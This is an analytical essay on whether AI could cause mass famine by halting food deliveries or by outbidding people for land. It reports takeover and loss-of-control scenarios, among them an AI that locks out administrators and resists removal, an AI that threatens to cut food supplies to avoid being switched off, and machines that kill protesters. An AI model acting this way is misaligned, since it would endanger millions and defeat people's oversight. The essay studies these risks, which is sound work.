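# Could an AI system cause mass death by cutting food supplies?

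## How food reaches people, and how a shortage becomes a famine

The food supply chain brings food from farms to households through storage, processing, transport and shops. City people depend on it almost completely because they grow very little of what they eat. Companies already run much of the chain with software, and they are handing some of that work to AI systems. This raises the question of whether an AI system could kill very large numbers of people by stopping food from reaching them, through a breakdown, an attack or a slow change in who can afford to eat.

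### A loaf of bread, from field to plate

Bread in Britain is a convenient example because trade bodies publish detailed figures on it. Flour supplies about a fifth of the population's energy and protein, according to the *Annual Review 2025* (2025) of UK Flour Millers, the mills' trade association. Bakers make about 12 million loaves a day.

The loaf starts with a farmer, who decides what to sow, when to harvest and when to sell. Software steers many tractors and supplies weather and price forecasts, but a farmer can bring in a crop without it. Wheat is harvested once a year, in late summer, and has to be stored for the rest of the year. Farmers keep some in their own barns. At the end of June 2025, shortly before the new harvest, when stores run low, merchants, ports and co-operatives held another 797,000 tonnes, according to *Cereal stocks* from the Agriculture and Horticulture Development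 Board (AHDB), which collects statistics for British farming.

The wheat then goes to Britain's 51 mills, which used 4.8 million tonnes in 2024/25, 69% of it British. Wheat buyers choose the grain, laboratory staff test it, and millers oversee the milling, while control systems run the machinery. The Federation of Bakers, in *Other industry data*, describes modern mills as automated, continuous-flow operations. The mills work day and night, yet the milling companies employ only a little over 2,500 people between them, including drivers and accountants, which suggests how much the machines do unattended.

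About 60% of the flour goes to large plant bakeries. People there develop recipes and keep the ovens working, while software typically schedules the production lines to match supermarket orders.

Software sets most of the quantities and timings between the bakery and the shelf, while people do most of the lifting and driving. The shop's till records each sale. A forecasting program estimates the next day's demand from past sales, the weather and the day of the week, then places an order, which a manager can usually change. In the warehouse, another program lists the trays for staff to load, and a route planner works out the lorries' rounds. Customers usually pay by card, which also needs computers. Good figures on how many of these orders go through without a person looking at them are hard to find, since trade bodies count tonnes and loaves.

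Nobody directs the whole food supply chain. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found in *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) that no single government department oversees the entire chain and its supporting parts, such as energy and transport. Businesses manage their own operations and prepare for disruptions themselves.

### Just-in-time supply and stock cover

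Most of those businesses, especially retailers, work "just in time", moving goods through quickly instead of keeping them in warehouses. This saves on storage and keeps prices down, but it leaves shops with little or no spare stock, so they depend on constant restocking. Manufacturers and cold stores hold some stock, which gives shops a small buffer.

Stock cover is the number of days that the food already in a place would feed its people without deliveries. For a mill, it is the amount in store divided by the amount the mill uses in a day. In the five weeks to 3 October 2026, British flour millers ground 494,600 tonnes of wheat, about 14,100 tonnes a day, and finished with 183,600 tonnes in store, or 13 days' cover, according to AHDB's *UK human and industrial cereal usage* (2026). They also held 47,400 tonnes of flour, a little over four days' output at roughly 11,300 tonnes a day.

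Early in the COVID-19 pandemic the millers' association, then called nabim, gave lower figures. It reported in *COVID-19* that mills had three to five days of grain and one to three days of flour, that bakeries had another one or two days of flour, and that bread went out to shops daily. On those figures, the last loaf would leave the bakery five to ten days after the last wheat reached the mill. AHDB's survey deserves more weight because it is based on tonnages, while nabim gave only rough ranges and was pressing ministers at the time to treat milling as critical. But AHDB's flour total includes starch and bioethanol, and its national figure can hide mills with much smaller stocks.

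The 797,000 tonnes further up the chain would keep the mills going for another 56 days at the same pace, if all of it suited milling and none went to livestock. So the country holds far more food than is visible in the shops. But wheat in a silo feeds a household only while the mill, the bakery and the lorries between them keep working, or if someone finds another way to deliver and cook it. A single figure for a country's stocks can therefore overstate or understate how long people could be fed.

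Britain's low food stocks have not so far left it without food. The National Audit Office found that businesses kept food available through the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and cyber-attacks on retailers, largely without government help. They could buy from somewhere else, move goods another way or sell through other shops. For example, Britain used to import about 300,000 tonnes of sunflower oil a year, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, imports fell by a quarter, to 224,000 tonnes in 2023. Some processors ran short for a while, and others switched to rapeseed oil. The UK government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024) found no sustained shortage of food items in three years of shocks, but warned that low stocks increase the risk where supplies come from only a few places.

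All of this evidence comes from shocks that left substitutes available. A shock that hit every supplier or every lorry at once would be different, and Britain has not experienced one recently. The food ministry told the National Audit Office that it is less confident about how businesses would cope without help over the next five to ten years.

### What counts as a famine

Empty shop shelves are much less severe than a famine. The standard scale for severity comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of aid agencies and governments that grades hunger in five phases (IPC, 2024). In phase 2, a household eats adequately but cannot afford some other essentials. In phase 3, it either goes short of food or keeps eating by using up things it needs to earn a living, such as seed or animals. By phase 4, its food shortages are large, malnutrition and deaths are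 rising, and the household is selling whatever it has left. Phase 5, "Catastrophe", begins when the household has run out of ways to cope.

That sequence best fits slow hunger in poor places. If deliveries to a rich city stopped suddenly, people would probably go through the steps in a different order, because they couldn't use savings or sell possessions to buy food from empty shops.

Famine is a classification for an area, and it requires three things together:

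- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five suffer from acute malnutrition;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day, or four in every 10,000 among children under five.

A household can therefore be in Catastrophe in a district that is not in famine. Where war or distance keeps surveyors out, analysts may classify a famine on "reasonable evidence", which means they have clear evidence for two of the thresholds and judge that the area has probably crossed the third. The IPC leaves formal declarations to governments and international agencies, and warns that a declaration comes after many people have died.

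The area can be a village, a city or a whole country, as the World Food Programme's chief economist, Arif Husain, explained in UN News' *What is famine?* So the death threshold converts easily into numbers for a city of ten million people:

10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 × 2 = 2,000 deaths a day, or about 60,000 in a 30-day month.

The 60,000 may include people who would have died anyway, because field surveys usually report the crude death rate, which is deaths from all causes per 10,000 people per day. In the terms of the Tufts Famine Hackathon glossary, total deaths are the baseline plus the excess. In a rich country the baseline is roughly a quarter of a death per 10,000 people per day, or about 7,500 deaths a month in this city. If the 60,000 counts every death, the excess is about 52,500. However, the IPC's wording ties the threshold to deaths from hunger and disease, in which case all 60,000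 are excess. The threshold is also a minimum, and the death rate in a famine can be well above it.

Many people in a city can die of hunger and its effects before conditions there count as famine. In phase 4, one step short of famine, between one and two people per 10,000 die each day, by the definition that the US aid agency USAID (2022) published. For ten million people, that is 30,000 to 60,000 deaths a month.

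The places now closest to famine are poor, and most of them are at war. On 27 November 2026, in FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026), the UN's food agencies named parts of Sudan and South Sudan as at risk of famine and listed conflict among the main drivers in 12 of the world's 16 hunger hotspots. Logistics break down in these crises mostly because fighting cuts roads and keeps aid out.

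### Food that exists and food that people can get

Availability means that enough food exists in a place, while access means that the people there can obtain it. *Poverty and Famines*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1981), made this distinction central to the study of famine. Sen wrote that starvation is "the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat", and that a lack of food in the area is only one possible cause.

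Sen's account rests on what he called entitlements, the things a person can rightfully obtain with what they own and what they can do. In his example, I own a loaf of bread because I bought it with money from selling an umbrella, which I made with my own labour from bamboo on my land. If any step fails, because no one wants umbrellas or bread triples in price, I go hungry even though the shop has bread.

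A person's exchange entitlement, as Sen called it, is the set of all combinations of goods they could get by trade or production using everything they own, including their ability to work. If no combination includes enough food, the person starves unless they receive charity. The set can shrink because food is scarce, but also because the person loses a job, wages fall behind prices, or other people grow richer and bid prices up. In that last case, the total food supply need not change.

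This also explains why famine affects people so unevenly. A sharecropper can eat their share of the harvest. A barber has to buy rice with the money from haircuts, so a jump in the price of rice can ruin the barber while the sharecropper still has food, even if the two were equally poor the year before. Many people in rich countries would be in the barber's position if they lost their jobs. Sen credited social security, more than average wealth, with keeping them from starvation.

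Sen's main evidence was historical. As he restated it in *Why is there so much hunger in the world?* (2013), the Bangladesh famine of 1974 came in a year of peak food availability, and the Bengal famine of 1943 and the Ethiopian famine of 1973 came without any substantial fall in output. Bowbrick (1986), in *The causes of famine*, argued that Sen's work on Bengal used unreliable statistics, misquoted its sources, and would make famines worse if governments acted on it. The last charge has some force as a warning, because a government that mistakes a real shortage for a problem of purchasing power and hands out money will mainly raise prices.

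How much rice Bengal had is a question for historians, but the distinction between availability and access holds whether or not there was a shortage, because most people experience even a true shortage as a price they can't pay. Sen told his 2013 audience that food production remains a major influence on who eats, and that ignoring it would be the opposite mistake.

A modern city can lose either its supply of food or people's access to it. If lorries stop coming, food becomes unavailable there, even if silos a hundred miles away are full of wheat. If the shops are full but card payments fail, or prices rise faster than wages, people can lose access to food that is still available. The remedies also differ, because restarting deliveries doesn't help someone who has no income.

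### Three outcomes and three routes

"Killing very large numbers of people" could mean mass death, a global catastrophe, or extinction. Mass death means a million or more excess deaths from one event. A global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, now about 830 million people. Extinction is the death of every human.

These lines are conventions, and others draw them differently. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, 2025) defines such a failure as a drop of 5–10% or more in global food supply that overwhelms governments and businesses. A loss like that might kill hundreds of millions of people or comparatively few, depending on how people shared the remaining food.

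At the famine threshold, a city of ten million would lose 60,000 people a month and take nearly 17 months to reach a million deaths. For a million people to die in one month at the same rate, famine would have to cover about 167 million people. For a global catastrophe, all of humanity would have to stay at the threshold for about 500 days. Higher death rates would shorten these times. Extinction would also have to include people who grow their own food and have never depended on a supermarket's computers.

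AI might leave people without food in three ways. First, AI systems that companies trust with ordering, storage and transport could break down or make bad decisions, stopping the movement of food though nobody intended it. Second, an AI system pursuing some aim of its own, or people using AI as a tool, could deliberately disrupt supplies. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches how to feed people after global disasters, warns in *How catastrophes impact access to food* that more powerful AI could let hackers attack larger systems, including those that transport and store food. Third, food could exist and move normally, but others could pay more for it, or for the land that grows it, raising prices beyond what many people can afford. This is Sen's case of other groups growing richer, except that the other groups are machines or their owners.

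Evidence for one route or outcome is not evidence for another. The cyber-attacks on Marks and Spencer and the Co-op in 2025 disrupted the retailers' core digital systems, so they are evidence about what happens when food companies lose software, but not about prices or whether an attacker could keep a whole country's systems down for months. British food prices rose 19.2% in the year to March 2023 while food stayed available, which shows that access to food can worsen without a shortage, though benefits and wages still kept people fed. A convincing case that one city of ten million could starve would fall far short of showing that a global catastrophe could happen, because killing a tenth of humanity would mean killing everyone in 83 such cities.

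## The case that an AI could kill millions by stopping food deliveries

On the fast route to mass death, an AI system stops food deliveries to many cities at once, and people starve before anyone can get the deliveries going again. Researchers on food security, infrastructure and AI each argue for parts of this. Put together in its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Cities hold little food, so they depend on deliveries that arrive almost every day.
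2. Computers run those deliveries, and many companies rely on the same suppliers of software, communications and electricity.
3. AI systems are gaining authority over these computers, and they are also getting better at breaking into computers that nobody has put them in charge of.
4. A single failure or attack can therefore stop deliveries in many places at once, so that no unaffected neighbour has enough spare food and lorries to help.
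5. Repair takes longer than the food lasts.

If all five hold for enough people, a million or more could die.

We can already observe, at least in rich countries, that cities hold little food and that computers coordinate its delivery. AI's role is also growing, but the argument needs it to grow well beyond its present size, which is a forecast. The argument also assumes that an AI failure could stop food deliveries to many cities at once and take longer to repair than the country's food would last. These are forecasts too, because nobody has yet seen either happen.

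### How long the food has to be missing

British mills hold about two weeks' wheat, and shops far less. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* that the world has "only a few months of stored food", and they expected it to run out before industry recovered unless countries prepared better. Their figure doesn't show how long a city could last, because much of the world's food is far from any city. It also concerns a loss of electricity and industry, a much larger event than a loss of software.

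How long a city's food stock lasts depends on how much food still arrives and how much people eat. If the stock would cover S days of normal eating, deliveries continue at a fraction d of normal, and people eat a fraction c of their usual amount, it lasts S ÷ (c − d) days. A ten-day stock runs out in ten days if deliveries stop and people eat normally, but it lasts 10 ÷ (0.7 − 0.5) = 50 days if half the deliveries get through and people eat 70% of their usual amount. So the argument holds only if deliveries stop almost completely or stay very low for a long time. Staff must also be unable to keep enough food moving by running orders, warehouses and transport by hand.

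Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the strongest claim about how quickly this could happen. Gruetzemacher argues that supply chains rely so heavily on digital systems that losing those systems for days could cause "complete supply chain catastrophe". Gruetzemacher does not estimate deaths and accepts that nothing like this has happened before, arguing that older supply chains were less fragile. That may be right, but there is no past case to check the claim against.

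Repairs could be slow because repair crews need the same things that have failed. Denkenberger and colleagues describe this problem in a scenario that starts with a pandemic. Too few staff come to work, and the power fails, followed by phones, water and fuel production. Without fuel or phones, companies can't deliver the spare parts that engineers need to restore the power. People in cities can't get food or water, many of them leave, and people cooperate in smaller and smaller groups. An AI could in principle start the same cycle, but only if the damage reached the electricity supply or something equally basic.

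### One failure in many places

A city household's dinner may involve the work of thousands of strangers, including those who supply seed, fertiliser and fuel. This complexity is mostly a benefit, because it lets a region with a good harvest feed one with a bad harvest and lets a few farmers feed everyone else. But it also replaces frequent local shortages with a small risk of a very large one, in which farms have plenty of food but no way to get it to the people who need it. Going back to simpler methods would be hard, since the main grain regions have few working animals left and few people who know how to use them.

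A long supply chain can survive many failures if they happen at different times. Suppose ten wholesalers supply a city, and each has a 1% chance of a serious breakdown in a given year. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten wholesalers use one program with a 1% chance of failing that year, the chance of losing all ten is one in a hundred. Engineers call this common-mode failure. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish it from propagation, where one service's failure causes another's, and point out that services failing together does not prove that one brought down the rest.

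AI could make both more likely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on advanced AI and the security of infrastructure, concludes that shared models and a small number of suppliers increase exposure to common-mode failure. It describes the evidence as sparse and doesn't treat the risk as wholly new. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of experts' views on AI and the environment, says that a failure could spread quickly through a food system that relied on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics, and that uniform technology would make the spread worse. For this reason, one of its experts, who works on food and water security, wanted farmers to keep a variety of crops and techniques. These mechanisms are plausible, but neither work measures how many food companies now share a supplier whose failure would stop them all.

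### AI's authority over food, and its skill at breaking in

Asaf Tzachor and colleagues wrote an early and influential account of these risks on farms, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. D'Agostino (2022) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they expected AI to help farmers spot disease early, predict yields and use less fertiliser, and that they wanted people to be equally clear about the dangers.

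Some of the dangers Tzachor and colleagues listed come from attackers, who could interfere with AI-driven machines that harvest, inspect or spray crops. Others come from mistakes, such as programming a robot with the wrong dose of water or herbicide, which can damage a whole crop. Even a system that works as intended can raise this year's yield at the expense of the soil. They also worried about fairness, because most farm data covers wheat, rice and maize, while many poor farmers grow crops such as cassava and sorghum. They proposed testing new systems in "digital sandboxes", supervised settings where researchers and farmers can find faults before general use.

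None of this is a claim that AI could starve a city. Tzachor and colleagues were writing about harvests, land and farmers' livelihoods, and a spoiled harvest causes hunger more slowly than halted deliveries because people can eat stored grain in the meantime. Tzachor told D'Agostino that about 50 cyber-attacks had hit food manufacturers, processors and packagers in two years, none of them catastrophic, and suggested that this might be because people had "not yet delegated a great deal of autonomy to machines" on farms. If so, the danger should grow as AI takes on more of the work. But there are other possible reasons. For example, the attackers mostly wanted ransoms, which gave them a reason to let the companies start up again.

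An AI could also take control of systems it hasn't been given. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, found that AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of a cyber-attack, except carrying out its final aim, with little or no human help. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### Infrastructure in writing on AI takeover

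Writers who fear that AI could overpower humanity often mention attacks on infrastructure, but they rarely discuss the effect on food supplies explicitly. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through numbers alone. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies could then build military equipment, develop weapons such as engineered diseases, or hack enough of the world's computers to disable or control most other people's equipment.

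That equipment might include the systems that move food, but Karnofsky doesn't explore that possibility. He also calls civilization "pretty robust", since it survived two world wars without seeming close to collapse. On that view, a temporary computer failure would not be enough to cause a collapse, and the danger comes from an opponent that can plan and keep fighting.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues catalogued catastrophic AI risks in 2023. Dubber and Lazar say that Hendrycks and colleagues describe many ways people could misuse AI and recognise that an AI might use cyber-attacks for its own ends, but offer only a general conjecture about how an AI that had escaped control would do its damage. Dubber and Lazar make the same complaint about much of the field, which they think shows that catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how it would happen. Their own account is more specific, but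 it deals with electricity, fuel and water, and with food only insofar as it depends on them.

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, come a little closer to making this case. They list transport, water and logistics among the services that a failure could interrupt, and note that logistical failure may create shortages. They don't consider how long a shortage would last or how many people would die. They deliberately leave out methods of causing harm, which is sensible, but one can estimate the effects of a shortage without describing how to cause it. They also insist that each step from a first failure to extinction needs its own evidence, and that widespread infrastructure failure would not be enough by itself.

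Lists of AI risks have the same gap. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, examines six commonly discussed dangers, including cyber-attacks and loss of control but not the loss of food supplies. Chin observes that debate about such risks often lacks concrete steps from hazard to harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) includes disruption of transport and energy among its examples of AI catastrophe, but treats the size of the losses as unknown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions an attack that "cripples humanity's infrastructure" without describing what would follow.

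In a more detailed scenario from the research institute RAND, organisations quickly adopt an AI that protects their networks, and at first it works well. Then it begins to treat slow human decisions as a security risk and locks the administrators out. Work at ports and hospitals slows severely, and people struggle to remove the AI because it is deeply embedded in the equipment and backups. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares the likely economic damage to that of a severe hurricane such as Maria, which closed ports in Puerto Rico in 2017, cut off electricity for months and cost about $90 billion. Maria did not cause a famine, but it hit one island, and the rest of the United States could still send food. The fast route assumes that no such help is available.

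Food deliveries haven't been analysed in the way the power grid has. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts with a loss of $100 billion and works back to what would cause it, a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. According to GovAI, the main obstacle for human attackers is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. If Karnofsky is right that hundreds of millions of AI copies could exist, they might remove much of that obstacle. A similar study of food would have to specify how many people lost deliveries, for how many days, and what share of their usual food still arrived.

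### Deaths as an aim, a threat or a side effect

An AI might stop food deliveries to kill people, to make them obey, or as a side effect of doing something else. These three cases require quite different conditions.

An AI would kill deliberately only if the deaths served its own goal or the goal of people giving it orders. It would have to stop food deliveries over a wide area and keep them stopped while millions of people tried to restart them. It would also have to survive the result. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that still depended on people would destroy itself by killing everyone. Human workers run the power stations, and AI chips last only about five to seven years and are replaced through one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. An AI that aimed at extinction would therefore first need machines that could do all of this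 work. One that aimed at fewer deaths could try to spare the workers it needed, but those workers and their families buy food from the same shops as everyone else.

An AI could, without killing anyone, threaten to cut off food unless people gave it money, computers or protection from being switched off. The threat would work only if people believed that the AI could stop deliveries and would restart them if they complied. Karnofsky suggests that threats might win the cooperation of political leaders or company heads, though he doesn't mention food. Dubber and Lazar argue that governments already value threats to infrastructure because the prospect of civilian deaths gives them leverage. Some states might even build a system to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their leadership. A government could then lose control of a weapon it had designed to kill civilians by attacking infrastructure.

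An AI could also have this leverage without making a threat. If companies relied on it so completely that switching it off would interrupt the food supply, people might leave it running even after they stopped trusting it. Both kinds of leverage would be weaker if companies could run food deliveries well manually. A threat leads to mass death only if the AI carries it out on a huge scale or loses control of what it has started.

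An AI could cause mass death as a side effect, without any hostile aim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how several AI systems, none of them pursuing harm, might react to one another and destabilise infrastructure faster than people could respond. This route requires the least of the AI, but after an accident usually nobody is working against the repair crews, so it is harder to see why deliveries would stay down for long. One possible reason comes from the RAND scenario, in which an AI resists removal because its task is to keep the network secure.

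People could also cut off food supplies themselves while trying to stop an AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Axios reported that the report judged AI systems at the time incapable of causing this. If a later system did, Gruetzemacher thinks governments might have to consider shutting down power and production as a last resort, even though this would disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Denkenberger and colleagues also mention that people might cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI.

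Such a shutdown could last a long time. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restored power before removing every working copy of the AI, they could face the same threat again. The AI would have to be so dangerous and widespread that governments saw no narrower way to stop it, but it would not have to control any food company or aim to starve anyone. The number of deaths would depend largely on whether governments had a plan for feeding people during the shutdown. Gruetzemacher considers food one of the easier problems to prepare for, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but says that no state has acted on their work.

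Whether any of these versions could kill a million people, or a tenth of humanity, depends on several questions:

- How long can people live once food deliveries stop, and how much food must still arrive to keep most of them alive?
- How different would the effects be in cities and in the countryside?
- Is losing computers enough to stop food for that long, or must electricity fail too?
- Could an AI gain control of enough of the food supply chain, and keep it while people tried to take it back?
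- Could people restore deliveries, or feed themselves in some other way, before large numbers of them died?

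## The case that people could starve because machines outbid them for land and food

Mass death could also come slowly, without an attack or a breakdown in food deliveries. In this scenario, machines, or the few people who own them, come to earn most of the world's income. They can outbid everyone else for land and energy, so landowners and companies serve them first. People lose access to food, in Sen's sense, well before the world runs short of it.

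### A story in which nobody means to kill anyone

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intends it. Critch and Tsimerman give a scenario with dates for the case that no one intends, which they call unintentional omnicide. They present it as possible but avoidable.

The story begins in 2026, when companies in many sectors let language models handle their business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and soon make up perhaps 2% of the figures on big-city streets. Many people come to see them as friends. By 2028 or 2029, people are arguing about whether robots are sentient, and more and more places give some robots the same legal rights as humans. Politicians come close to promising that they will follow their AI advisers, and some countries eventually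 let AI systems stand for office.

In one scenario, robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost all paid work, and they become the main producers and buyers of goods and most of the voters.

Then, in one region after another, farming pays less than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food supplies shrink, and in some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years after the world abandons farming, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

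The word "unintentional" fits the famine better than the killing of protesters. The story also depends heavily on robots having legal rights. If people own the robots, they also own the robots' earnings, so the rich may outbid the poor, but machines can't outbid humanity as a whole. The law would have to change extraordinarily fast to give millions of machines the right to own property and vote by about 2030.

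### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument that doesn't depend on robots being citizens. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, the money stops going mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Companies that keep humans in charge may also lose to competitors run by AI.

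Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. For example, food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free. This might happen because AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on when other business pays better.

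People could starve this way without anyone intending it. An earlier essay by Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares such processes to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going even if one person wanders off, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, a farmer who refused to sell to a solar company would not stop the neighbours from selling.

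Falling wages would be the most direct way for most people to lose their food. Matthew Barnett sets out the theory in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means technology that can replace people in every job. Barnett describes the economy's output, Y, as

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human or machine), K is capital such as factories, and W is land. A worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow k times while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by k⁻ᶜ. For example, if c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves wages. Better technology can offset this for a long time, but Barnett expects it to reach physical limits eventually.

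In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed pay back up. If machines can do every job, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, but says this does not mean people will starve, because they may have other income.

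Other economists' models give less bleak results. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also expects computers to become able to do all economically valuable work. But in his model, output eventually grows in proportion to computing power and labour, and no fixed supply of land limits it, so the mechanism that lowers wages in Barnett's model is absent.

Automation may not make land more expensive, even if land is scarce. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), land rents rise only if total spending on automated goods falls. Suppose people have 100 units of income besides rent and spend 40 on automated goods. They add the rent they receive to the remaining 60 and split the total equally between land and everything else. Total rent is then 60. If automation makes the goods so cheap that people spend only 20 on them, rent rises to 80. But if people buy so many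 more goods that they spend 50, rent falls to 50. Song tests the model only with simulated numbers. The model can show who gets the land but not who starves, because it doesn't include a minimum amount of food that a person needs.

### Wheat against solar panels

Solar panels already earn far more per hectare than crops. USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) puts this season's average US farm price at $6.30 a bushel for wheat and $4.70 for maize, with a maize yield of 181.2 bushels an acre. US wheat yields have recently averaged about 50 bushels an acre.

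Solar panels that turn to follow the sun generate 970 megawatt-hours per hectare a year, according to a Berkeley Lab estimate reported by DP Tribune. Developers were offering to sell solar power for an average of $61.40 per megawatt-hour in the second quarter of 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *Europe Solar PPA Prices Rise In Q2 2026 As US Market Softens* (2026).

| Use of one hectare | Yearly output | Price | Yearly revenue |
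|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 124 bushels | $6.30 | about $780 |
| Maize | 448 bushels | $4.70 | about $2,100 |
| Solar panels | 970 megawatt-hours | $61.40 | about $59,600 |

Solar brings in about 76 times as much as wheat and 28 times as much as maize. But most of that money pays for equipment, and a bidder can offer for land only what is left after other costs. Berkeley Lab (2025) puts the average cost of power from large solar plants at $60 per megawatt-hour without tax credits, or about $58,200 a year for this hectare. Even so, a developer who could spare 5% of revenue for land could pay about $3,000 a hectare each year, nearly four times what the wheat earns before seed and fuel costs.

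Solar developers want so little land that they haven't displaced the food supply. Large solar plants covering 0.6% of the country's land could power the whole United States, according to research cited in *Land Use & Solar Development* by SEIA, the American solar industry's trade body. Once developers have secured the sites they need, neighboring farmers can't get the same price for their land.

Solar projects also have plenty of other land to choose from. *Beyond Prime Farmland* (2025) estimates that undeveloped and farmed land in the eastern United States could hold 11.6 terawatts of solar, against a target of 0.453 terawatts. About 6 terawatts would fit on forest, grassland and rangeland, without using any prime farmland. Farmers also tend to give up their worst fields first. *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (2025), which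 models a solar project in Michigan, describes unproductive or fallow land as likely to be used before productive cropland.

American electricity demand would have to grow about 16-fold for solar panels to cover all the country's maize and soybean land, assuming every panel were built there. Farmers are harvesting 174.4 million acres (about 70.6 million hectares) of the two crops this year. Panels on all of it would produce about 68,000 terawatt-hours a year, and the country now uses roughly 4,300. Demand would take about 94 years to grow that much at 3% a year, about 29 years at 10%, and about 12 years at 25%. Demand would have to reach only 1.6 times today's level for panels to cover a tenth of the land, but losing a tenth would not cause a famine, since much of the crop feeds animals or becomes fuel.

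If solar panels on cropland supplied all the world's electricity, demand would have to grow nearly 50-fold from about 32,000 terawatt-hours a year before they took up all of the roughly 1.6 billion hectares. The true threshold is probably higher, because some panels would go on deserts and roofs and some power would come from other sources. Panels are also improving. Berkeley Lab's *Utility-scale PV's power (MW/acre) and energy (MWh/acre) density have improved significantly* (2022) reports that the typical yearly output per acre of new American plants with tracking rose by 25% from 2011 to 2019. Berkeley Lab also expects land costs to rise as competition for the best sites grows.

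Poor people could go hungry before the fields disappeared. Suppose demand for solar land grew so much that wheat farmers everywhere had to pay an extra $3,000 a hectare to keep their land. If yields stayed the same, wheat would have to sell for about $31 a bushel, nearly five times today's price. Enough wheat for 2,000 calories a day would cost about 66 cents at the farm gate, up from 14. A rich household would barely notice, but a family living on two or three dollars a person a day could no longer afford enough other food, fuel or medicine.

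### Owners, voters and taxpayers

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most optimistic reply in *Life after work*. They agree that full automation would probably make wages collapse, but point out that people also live on investments, rents and government payments. They calculate that if the economy grew tenfold, American tax revenue could fund payments of more than $150,000 a year to every adult. They have an interest in the answer because their company, Mechanize, aims to bring about full automation, but their evidence doesn't depend on that interest. Public social spending in developed countries rose from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%. Much of it supports elderly and disabled people, which suggests that governments also feed people whose work they don't need.

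A rich economy could also feed everyone cheaply. Supplying everyone on Earth with 2,000 calories of wheat a day would cost about $410 billion a year at today's farm-gate price, or roughly a third of one per cent of world output. At the higher price it would cost about $2 trillion, still under 2%. People who kept even a small share of a much larger economy could afford to eat, and a tax on land rents could help feed those who had nothing. Landowners would also be protected because they could refuse any offer for their land.

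All of these protections depend on political power. A farmer keeps a field only if courts and police enforce the title, and a pensioner's shares are worth something only if company law makes managers pay dividends. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on the state to protect them. Using the state to fix the economy would, in their words, only shift the burden. They compare the future state to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, with machines for police and soldiers, would have less to fear from voters. If it also paid most people's income, it would gain power over them.

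Barnett and colleagues use Qatar as a hopeful example. Migrants make up 94% of its workforce, while citizens receive generous benefits, including a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. In their comparison, humans would be the citizens and machines the migrants. But this arrangement works only while the state keeps treating humans as the privileged group, and Critch and Tsimerman describe what happens when it stops. The example also shows how sharply a rich state can limit its generosity to its own citizens. Barnett and colleagues accept that people with only their wages to live on might starve, but consider the risk quite small "for citizens of high-income democracies". Most people live elsewhere, and a country with no AI companies to tax could face higher food prices without any of the new wealth. The first deaths would probably come in such countries.

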